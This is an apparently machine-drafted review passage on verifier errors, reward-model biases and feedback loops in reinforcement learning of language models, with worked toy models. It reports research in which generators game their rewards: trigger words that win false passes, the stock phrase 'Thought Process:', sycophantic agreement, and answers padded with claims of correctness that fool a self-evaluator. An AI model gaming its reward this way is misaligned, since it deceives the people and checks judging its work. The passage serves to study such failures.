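This is a mild kind of noise, because the flips are redrawn each time a problem comes up and no problem stays mislabelled. Independently flipping only 10% of attempts or individual test results reduced the best scores by about 3 to 5 points, mostly in comparisons with one or two runs. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% for real tests.

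Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between generators. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards on a share of the questions. A Qwen model scored 75.9% on a mathematics benchmark with no rewards flipped and still reached 72.0% with 40% flipped. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies wrong reference answers that resemble the generator's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported that a model trained only on wrong answers did nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the rest had accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers.

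The wrong answers came from the same Qwen model being trained, so the labels rewarded mistakes it was already prone to make. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Gupta and Joshi still class these as errors a generator cannot exploit, because each wrong answer applies to only one question and teaches the generator nothing it could exploit on others. Both descriptions fit the result: accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong labels grows, without a sudden collapse.

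Errors in human labels caused similar losses in accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

### Errors that a generator learns to trigger

To test the effect of systematic false passes, Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task with a known right answer. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. In one set of runs, the verifier also passed any answer containing a particular trigger word. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with no trigger word, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

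The words had such different effects because the generator learned the behaviour that usually goes with each one. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, whereas with "python" it wrote what looked like code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. Accuracy tended to level off early when a common trigger had a positive conditional advantage, and collapsed when the advantage was negative. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

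J can be high when training starts, so it gives little warning of this. If few wrong answers contain the trigger, the false-pass rate is low at first. As the generator adopts the trigger, nearly every wrong answer passes and J approaches 0. A verifier with a lower initial false-pass rate can even give worse results. With a verifier that accepted answers within a set distance of the truth, accuracy leveled off. Halving the accepted range, so that only errors on one side passed, lowered the initial false-pass rate but made the results worse, apparently because it pushed the generator to overestimate or underestimate.

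Systematic false fails were usually less harmful. When the verifier failed every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False fails train the generator to avoid a format, and it can often switch to another. Switching formats does not help if the verifier fails every answer in an entire subject.

Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step largely restored accuracy in the runs that had levelled off. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the generator usually kept using the trigger.

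A generator doesn't always learn to exploit a verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment with incomplete unit tests in which false passes raised the training reward by 8.37 points. The false passes did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed. In another experiment, however, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock reasoning phrases, and 94% of the generator's outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:".

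Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what makes a bias easy to find. They gave a generator a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as the generator praising its own answer. Across four features and two datasets, the generator exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

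When a run began exploiting the bonus depended on whether the feature accompanied successful outputs early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature among successful outputs divided by the odds among unsuccessful ones. The three runs with ratios above 0.9 began exploiting the bonus by step 116, and the two with ratios below 0.6 did so only after step 450. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern fits the conditional-advantage results. Training makes a feature that accompanies good answers more common even before the generator exploits the bonus.

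### Biases from checking only the best candidates

*Selective checking* means verifying only the outputs that the system rates highly. Suppose verifying a program from the coding assistant requires an expert's review, and to save money the company sends the expert only programs that the reward model gives more than a 50% chance of success. Programs that use recursion, in which a function calls itself, succeed 70% of the time, but the reward model predicts 40%.

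Say a batch contains 800 programs that use loops and 200 that use recursion. The reward model predicts a 60% success rate for the loop programs and 40% for the recursive ones. The company checks only the loop programs and finds that 480 succeed, exactly as predicted. When the reward model trains on these results, they provide no evidence for changing its estimate for recursion. It gives the next batch of recursive programs 40% again, and the company again leaves them unchecked.

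The error can then spread. If the generator trains on the reward model's scores, it will write fewer recursive programs. If the company builds new test cases from verified programs, none will come from recursive programs. The reward model, the generator and the evaluation protocol can all become biased against recursion, even though the expert never made a mistake and the false-pass and false-fail rates are both zero.

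Overestimates are more likely to be corrected. If the reward model predicted 70% success for a class of programs that succeeds 40% of the time, the company would check those programs, and training on the resulting labels would lower the prediction. A reward model that starts with equal errors in both directions will therefore tend to be left with mostly underestimates.

An underestimate can easily start by chance. Suppose the company checks five programs of each new kind before applying the cut-off, and the reward model predicts each kind's observed success rate. A kind that succeeds 70% of the time has a 16% chance of succeeding at most twice in those five checks, which would put it below the cut-off permanently. In practice, a reward model might still correct the underestimate by generalising from other programs, and checking a few low-scoring programs at random would expose the error.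 Systems that verify every attempt, as RLAnything does, avoid this problem.

Researchers studying decisions about people call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who examined bail decisions in 2017. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases the defendant beforehand. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which sees repayment only on loans it makes, and an employer, which sees job performance only for people it hires.

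Standard statistical corrections often fail here. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that they often fail even when the data record everything that influenced the decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under assumptions that include strict overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of receiving a label. A fixed cut-off gives low-scoring programs no chance of receiving one. The company knows the score that decided each check, which is an advantage over someone studying bail, where a judge may act on information that nobody recorded.

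Predictive policing adds a feedback loop, because officers find crime where the system sends them and those discoveries become the data for its next prediction. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) proved in a mathematical model that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes similar work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a commercial system that directed police to predominantly Black neighbourhoods.

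The policing loop can sustain overestimates as well as underestimates, because more patrols find more crimes. An AI system would behave similarly if it counted successes instead of calculating a success rate. A kind of program that the company checks 800 times can have more recorded successes than a better kind that it checks 20 times.

### How human comparisons reward agreement

When a system learns from human preferences, people act as the verifier, and their errors often follow a pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces one such pattern from the raters to the generator. It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user's prompt states or implies. For a given prompt, the *reward gap* is the average learned reward of answers that agree with the belief minus that of answers that correct it.

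Only mixed comparisons, between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, can create this gap. A comparison of two agreeing answers shows which of them raters like better, but says nothing about how agreement compares with correction. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. Shapira and colleagues define the bias B as the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

over all mixed pairs. They prove that the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive, provided that the preferences fit the model used to learn the reward. For this version of B, that is the exponential formula from the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots.

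B averages log-odds, so its sign can differ from the majority preference. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but B is about −0.09, so the learned reward is higher on average for the correcting answer.

If real preferences don't fit the formula, a second theorem guarantees a positive gap only if B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. For example, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, B must exceed about 0.22.

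When training applies only light pressure toward high rewards, the generator becomes more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't (a positive gap). Under heavier pressure, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when the gap is negative. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

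Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers produced more agreement as N grew on those prompts, and less on the rest. The difference in average reward therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though a different model had written the answers used to measure it.

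They also conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because the rater may share the mistaken belief. They did not test this.

### Biases measured in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined four reward models that score near the top of a standard benchmark and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. To test for length bias, they gave the models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer and two versions of a correct answer, one averaging 171 words and the other padded to 477. The DeBERTa model chose the padded correct answer far more often than the short one. Several newer models did the reverse and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, so this looks like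 overcorrection.

All five models rewarded confident wording. When a correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also rated wrong answers higher when stated plainly than when hedged, although the hedged version is more honest.

Fein and colleagues measured model style as how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward for each of ten language models. The table gives the average size of the correlation and how often each reward model sided with a user's suggestion on questions it answered correctly without one.

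| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion | Average style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.12 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.10 |

An average correlation of 0.1 is weak and accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models, however, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. This could matter in a feedback loop if the reward model favours the generator's own style, because the generator would then earn reward for sounding more like itself. Fein and colleagues measured the reward models' preferences but did not train generators on these rewards, so they did not test how far a generator would exploit those preferences.

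They also tried to remove the biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to a feature and subtracting it. This reduced the length and confidence biases with little loss of overall accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy, because the reward models became less likely to side with users, whether the users were right or wrong.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

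Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a generator trains on a reward after someone has corrected a single bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps on general prompts, using Skywork-Llama-8B as a frozen reward model. To discourage long answers, they changed the reward to

R′ = R − λ × (tokens / 100),

where R is the reward model's score and a token is a word or part of a word. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. At λ = 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points, and at λ = 8 it loses 24.

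The penalty shortened the generator's answers as intended, but its answers also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty (λ = 0) left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

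Suppose a reward model cannot tell which of two answers is right. It gives a long, hedged answer 2 points for length and takes off 1 for hedging, and it gives a short, confident answer 0. The long answer wins by a point. If a developer removes the length bonus, the long answer drops to −1 and the short one wins. The reward model favoured confidence from the start, but the length bias outweighed it.

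Lamparth and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing bias corrections cannot show whether they will work during training. Developers typically estimate a bias on a fixed set of answers, subtract it, and check the corrected reward on similar answers. Training then moves the generator toward other answers, where length, confidence and quality may be related differently. A correction might remove the bias, shift the generator toward another bias, or overcorrect and make the answers worse. They prove that corrections with these three different effects can give identical results on the fixed set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

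The experiment covers only one generator and one reward model, and a gentler penalty might have done less harm. But Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution or overcorrection. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two generators, either by training them with it or by using it to select their best answers, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

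## How a shared bias grows or dies out

Whether training removes a bias or spreads it through the whole system can depend on how common the bias is at the start. A toy model with two kinds of output, made for this reference, shows how this happens. Its round numbers do not come from an experiment.

### A shortcut under fixed tests

Suppose the coding assistant writes two kinds of program. A share p of them use a shortcut, such as dropping the remainder, and are wrong. The rest are correct. The company's tests pass correct programs with probability g = 0.9 and shortcut programs with probability f = 0.6. These tests are both the verifier and the evaluation protocol. In each round, the generator trains on the programs that passed, then writes the two kinds in the same proportions as in that training data.

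With p = 30%, a batch of 1,000 programs contains 300 shortcuts and 700 correct programs. The tests pass 180 of the shortcuts and 630 of the correct ones, so shortcuts make up 180 of the 810 passes, and p falls to 22%. In general, each round changes the odds of a shortcut by the factor f/g:

p/(1 − p) → (f/g) × p/(1 − p).

Here f/g is 2/3, so after seven rounds the odds have shrunk by a factor of 17, and p is about 2.4%. The tests miss most of the shortcuts, but they still eliminate the habit because they pass correct programs more often. The difference g − f, which Rad and colleagues call J, is positive here.

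### When the company revises the tests

Suppose the company also updates its tests. The reward model has learned from false passes to give shortcuts high scores. When a test rejects a program that the reward model scores highly, the company assumes the test is wrong and relaxes it.

Assume that the reward model vouches for a rejected shortcut with probability p, since it likes the shortcut more the more often it has seen it. The tests reject a share 1 − f of the shortcuts, and the company reverses a share p of those rejections, so

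f → f + p(1 − f).

Both p and f update from their values at the start of the round.

| Case | Round | Shortcuts (p) | Shortcut pass rate (f) | Measured pass rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests, from 30% | 0 | 30.0% | 0.60 | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| | 7 | 2.4% | 0.60 | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Revised tests, from 10% | 0 | 10.0% | 0.60 | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| | 7 | 1.4% | 0.71 | 89.7% | 98.6% |
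| | 20 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| Revised tests, from 30% | 0 | 30.0% | 0.60 | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| | 3 | 16.6% | 0.82 | 88.7% | 83.4% |
| | 7 | 14.2% | 0.91 | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| | 10 | 15.1% | 0.94 | 90.6% | 84.9% |
| | 20 | 27.6% | 0.99 | 92.6% | 72.4% |
| | 30 | 51.7% | 1.00 | 95.2% | 48.3% |
| | 50 | 89.8% | 1.00 | 99.0% | 10.2% |

When shortcuts start at 10%, f settles near 0.73 because the reward model soon has almost no shortcuts left to approve. When they start at 30%, the first seven rounds also bring improvement, with shortcuts falling by half and accuracy rising from 70% to 86%. But by round seven f has passed 0.9, so the tests pass shortcuts more often than correct programs, and further training makes shortcuts more common. By round 22 the assistant is less accurate than when it started, even though the measured pass rate has risen throughout.

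At round seven, the system with revised tests has a slightly higher pass rate than the one with fixed tests (90.1% against 89.3%), although it writes almost six times as many faulty programs. A pass rate above 90% is a warning sign in this model, because correct programs alone would give exactly 90%. But the company would have to know g to notice this, and finding g requires a set of programs that it already knows to be correct.

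### Where the threshold lies

Shortcuts decline while f is below g and spread once f is above it, so the question is whether f gets that far before the shortcuts run out. Each revision multiplies the rejection rate for shortcuts, 1 − f, by the generator's true accuracy, 1 − p. Writing a for the accuracy in each round, the rejection rate after t rounds is

1 − f = 0.4 × a₀ × a₁ × … × aₜ₋₁.

The tests lose their advantage when this falls below 0.1, which happens when the product of the accuracies falls below 0.25. With a starting share of 10%, the product levels off at about 0.67. With a starting share of 30%, it is 0.23 after seven rounds. The dividing line between these outcomes, with these settings, is a starting share of about 17%.

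Just above that line, the failure is slow and easy to miss. Shortcuts decline from 18% to about 1% by round 45. They begin to return only then, as f passes 0.9. An accurate audit at round 45 would find almost nothing wrong with the generator.

The speed of revision also matters. If f rises half as much in each round, a start of 30% becomes safe. The shortcut disappears, and f levels off near 0.85.

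Fixing the generator alone may not be enough once f is too high. Suppose the company notices the problem at round 10 and swaps in a generator that uses the shortcut only 1% of the time. The tests still pass 94% of shortcuts and 90% of correct programs, so the odds of a shortcut start growing again by about 5% a round unless the company also repairs the tests.

Unlike the model, real training doesn't copy the mix of passed programs exactly, and a penalty for moving away from a reference model would slow the generator's changes. The model also assumes that the generator never discovers a second shortcut. With a finite number of programs, a very rare shortcut could vanish by chance. The rule for f is a guess about how a team might handle disagreements between its tests and its reward model, and a team with an anchor would sometimes lower f again. The 17% figure therefore applies only to this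 example. The existence of a threshold depends less on these assumptions, and several published theories also have one.

### What theory says about a fixed evaluator

Rad and colleagues mostly treat the verifier's error rates as constant, but note that they may drift as the generator and the source of its rewards change together. If they do drift, the sign of J gives only the current direction of learning. This happens in the toy model, where J starts at 0.3 and is negative by round seven.

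The theory also predicts that even with a good verifier, training concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, so a system can lose variety without losing accuracy.

A verifier can also have a bias that no amount of training removes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, where the task is to estimate the true coefficients θ\*. The first estimate comes from real data. In each later round, the current estimate generates synthetic data, a verifier filters them, and the next estimate uses only the data that pass. The verifier uses its own estimate of the coefficients, θc, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what θc predicts. The distance between θc and θ\* is the verifier's bias.

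The main theorem gives a bound on the distance between the estimate after k rounds, θₖ, and the verifier's θc:

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + noise,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the amount of verified data per round keeps growing. The estimate therefore converges to θc, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's knowledge centre, and reaches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but does not change the destination.

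A biased verifier can still help for a while. The first estimate contains random error because there is little real data, and filtering removes some of that error. If filtering removes more error than the verifier's bias adds, early rounds bring the estimate closer to the truth. Later rounds may then move it away from the truth and toward θc. Improvement in each of the first three rounds is therefore weak evidence that the thirtieth will help.

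In the toy model, by contrast, fixed tests that pass 60% of shortcuts eventually eliminate them, because the generator has only two options and the correct one passes more often. In the regression, the estimate can move in small steps to the wrong answer that the verifier scores highest. Real generators have many options, so the regression is probably the better guide to the long-run effect of a fixed but biased evaluator.

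Yi and colleagues' experiments fit the theory reasonably well, though none of them changes the verifier between rounds. In one, an image generator started from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. It reached 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures scored 17.56. The verifier in the strongest runs had also trained on those 60,000 pictures, so it brought a good deal of outside information into the loop. With verifiers trained on fewer pictures, the generator stopped improving early or produced worse images.

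Errors can also settle at an intermediate level. In Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, the model's weights never change. The agent stores its past answers, grades them itself and consults similar ones on new tasks. Let p now be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with clean memories and κ measures how much bad memories mislead it. If the grader approves wrong answers with probability ℓ and right ones with probability s, the wrong share of newly trusted memories is

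eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

In an agent that writes database queries, the grader approved 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, with e₀ = 0.32 and κ = 0.38. With these values, the formula predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, compared with 28% if memory did not feed back into behaviour. Asadolahi and colleagues observed 42%. The close match is encouraging, although the parameters and the outcome both come from records of the same agent.

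The bad memories never die out here, even though the grader prefers right answers, because the agent keeps making new mistakes at the base rate e₀. The toy model has no such source of new mistakes. Complete corruption still has a threshold, which is κ = 0.68 when the formula uses the measured values, well above the 0.38 observed in the agent. The theory assumes that the grader's error rates stay fixed, so it does not cover a grader that learns from the memories it has approved.

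### Models that change the data they learn from

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework. If a bank deploys a model with parameters θ, the next data come from a distribution D(θ). The bank then retrains on those data, deploys the new model, and repeats the process.

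A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If the data change too much, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 with each retraining.

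A stable model may not have the lowest average squared error. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ and a model with parameter θ predicts 0.5 + θ. The model is stable at θ = 0.25, where the prediction and the true chance are both 0.75. The average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the model predicts 0.83 and the true chance is 0.77. This forecast is less accurate, but the error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the model has made the coin more predictable. A measured loss can therefore improve because the model has changed the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react only weakly to the model.

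This theory requires a fixed map from models to data, so that deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. Revising the tests breaks this assumption, because the same generator would receive different labels in June than in July.

Two later papers relax the limit on how strongly the data may react to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability however the data depend on the model. The algorithms only need an average loss that approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The stable result is a random mixture of models, where no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. In the alternating example, switching between predictions just above and just below one half would be nearly stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal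 Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach this kind of stability with few deployments, because releasing a new model often costs far more than collecting data.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, goes further for a narrower class of problems. Suppose a video's average watch time is αf\* + βh, where f\* is the video's quality and h is the platform's prediction, which matters because the platform promotes videos it expects to do well. If training uses squared error with a penalty δ on large predictions, then

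fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ).

Each round multiplies what remains of the starting model by β/(1 + δ). If this factor is below 1, the predictions converge to a multiple of f\*. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, nine tenths of each outcome comes from the platform's own prediction, but the ranking of videos still eventually reflects quality.

For verified outcomes, f\* includes everything in the recorded outcome that does not depend on the model. If a verifier always passes programs that drop the remainder, that error is as stable as the programs' quality, and retraining will preserve both. The theorem is therefore reassuring about biases in the starting model but not about a constant bias in the verifier. Hardt also allows β to differ between items, in which case the items with the strongest feedback end up with inflated predictions, which can change the ranking.

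Of the works on performative prediction discussed here, Hardt's comes closest to modeling a changing evaluator. One extension lets both the stable signal and the feedback vary over time. As long as the feedback stays below a fixed limit, the effect of the starting point fades, but the system may never settle.

The same paper works out how much real data a language model needs when it also trains on its own output. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, the model's distance from the real distribution is multiplied by λ each round. With 10% real data, the distance halves about every seven rounds. The real share can decline over time if it does so slowly enough. The distance still shrinks toward zero with real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never falls below half its initial value with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

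Keeping all the old data makes progress much slower. If every round adds 10% real and 90% generated data to a growing pool, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These results assume that nobody filters the generated data. A filter that prefers a particular shortcut would counteract the correction from the real data in every round.

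### When the reward is the model's own confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* does let the evaluator change, because each new generator's log-probabilities become the next rewards. The paper's guarantee concerns the model's favourite answer to a prompt, meaning the one it considers most likely. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of prompts on which the favourite has probability 1 − δ or less is, with high probability, at most of the order of

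(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is the starting model's average of 1 divided by the favourite's probability, so a model that gives every favourite a probability of 2% has κ₀ = 50. The constant c is the lowest probability any favourite receives on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and the runner-up. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero, that the model class contains the ideal result of each update, and that a regularisation setting is small.

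The second term in the brackets decays exponentially with the number of rounds, but removing it can at most halve the bound. Because c covers the starting model too, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first. The paper emphasises the decay and presents it as proof that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, in contrast to a single round, which can fail badly when κ₀ is about as large as n. The term's limited effect weakens that interpretation, and much of the stability that the theorem describes comes from the assumption that c stays well above zero.

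The guarantee also covers only the model's confidence, not whether its favourite answer is right. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. If the reward has the same weight as the penalty for changing the model, each ideal update squares the odds between the two answers. A wrong answer that starts at 30% falls to 16% and then 3%. One that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. The wrong answer takes over if it starts above 50%, and the model becomes confident and consistent on either side of that threshold.

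The theorem helps to explain why self-rewarding training can stabilise instead of collapsing, but it gives no reason to expect a model to correct a mistake it already favours. It also does not cover scoring against written criteria, as in the Llama 2 experiments. Such scoring could in principle provide more information than log-probabilities do.

### When the evaluator learns from the generator

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is probably the published theory closest to the toy model. In its setup, a model generates several candidates, users pick the one they like best, and the next model trains on the picks. Meanwhile, the users' preferences move toward the average of what the model now produces. The evaluators here are people, but the equations would apply equally to a reward model that drifts in the same way.

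Wei and colleagues prove that if training uses only the picked outputs, the system has many possible end points, at each of which the model produces a single kind of output that users have come to prefer. Any kind with a large enough initial advantage takes over. But if features are class probabilities, as in the paper's image experiments, the proof applies only if a class already accounts for more than 87.5% of the output.

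Mixing in enough reference data as an anchor leaves only one possible end point, wherever the loop starts. The amount required is again large, and it grows as users distinguish more sharply between candidates. Generated data can make up at most one sixth of the mix when users barely distinguish at all, about 0.3% at a moderate setting, and about one part in ten billion at the setting used in the main experiments. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case figures, and in practice far less reference data was sufficient.

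In those experiments, an image generator trained for 20 rounds on pictures from ten classes. When there was no reference data and users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When users preferred cats instead, cats came to dominate. When reference data (real pictures) made up 90% of each training batch, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

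This supports the claim about reference data better than the claim about two-way drift. Preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the original preferences still made up about 82% of the total. They also started fully in favour of the class that won. Fixed preferences would presumably have produced much the same result.

The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the output. When reference pictures made up half of each batch, with equal numbers from every class, all four classes ended up below 8%. When they made up only a third of the batch but were chosen to favour those four classes, all four stayed above 8%. Reference data works better when it covers the cases that the loop tends to lose, which requires knowing what those cases are.

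*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) finds a threshold of trust between people and AI systems above which at least one member of the group is certain never to reach the truth. In its model, each member forms beliefs partly from the others' reports, and a matrix records how much weight each member gives to every other. The group crosses the threshold when the matrix's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the whole loop amplifies a signal, is above 1. In a group of 100 people and one AI, this happens if the people and the AI give each other's reports a weight above 0.1. Large groups can therefore lock in a false belief even when no one relies heavily on any single source. The paper notes that other forces can pull a real group away from this outcome.

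*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward model is retrained on the generator's latest output. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed during each generator update. The paper shows that if the update accounted for the next retraining, the generator would maximise the current reward plus a correction for how each output would change the reward model.

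With squared-error training, the correction for an output is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is U − r, the output's true value minus its current score. The second is how far retraining on that output would move the reward model's scores for the generator's outputs in general. When the second factor is positive, an overrated output gets a negative correction, because retraining on an accurate label would soon lower the generator's scores in general. Training that accounted for this later drop would therefore discourage the generator from exploiting the error. Ordinary training omits the correction, so it pushes the generator toward overrated outputs, and the reward model ends up training mostly on those.

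Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse" and propose adding an approximation of the correction as a penalty. Their derivation assumes that the reward model trains almost to completion between generator updates and that its loss has a single minimum, which large neural networks do not generally satisfy. In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

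This theory lets the reward model and the generator change but assumes the labels are correct. If a label is a false pass, U in the formula becomes the verifier's mistaken value, and the gap between U and the inflated score shrinks or disappears. The correction then no longer discourages the output. If the reward model has not yet learned the verifier's error, the correction encourages outputs that would train the reward model to make the same error.

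## What happens when generators and evaluators train each other

In some experiments with real systems, the generator learned to win approval for wrong answers, while in others the generator and the evaluator both improved on tests that neither could alter. Several of these systems edit the model's instructions or a program it has written, rather than its weights, and these loops can go wrong too.

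### A model that marks its own mathematics

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems without using the reference answers. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its latest weights, then read each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Each update therefore changed the generator and the evaluator together, while the problems and the question stayed fixed. Rentschler and Roberts measured accuracy separately by comparing the final answers with the reference answers.

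At first, training on the evaluator's reward worked about as well as training on the reference answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with either reward. But when training on the evaluator's reward continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Many repeated the final answer over and over or included claims that it had to be correct, and the evaluator tended to mark them correct.

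Adding more evaluators did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the live model and three frozen models from other developers, hoping the four would have different weaknesses. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found phrasings that most evaluators accepted.

The shared weights may not be the cause of the collapse. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the starting model gave about the same accuracy as an evaluator that kept training with the generator. With two other frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined, much as it did when Hong and colleagues froze Cooper's reward model. The evaluator kept training in all the long runs, so we can't tell from them whether training the generator and evaluator together hastens or delays the collapse.

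Rentschler and Roberts stabilised training by putting the reference answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of problems. When they did this for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run, and with 1% it fell only slightly. They suggest that the reference answers anchor the evaluator's judgements of correctness, but they did not test this.

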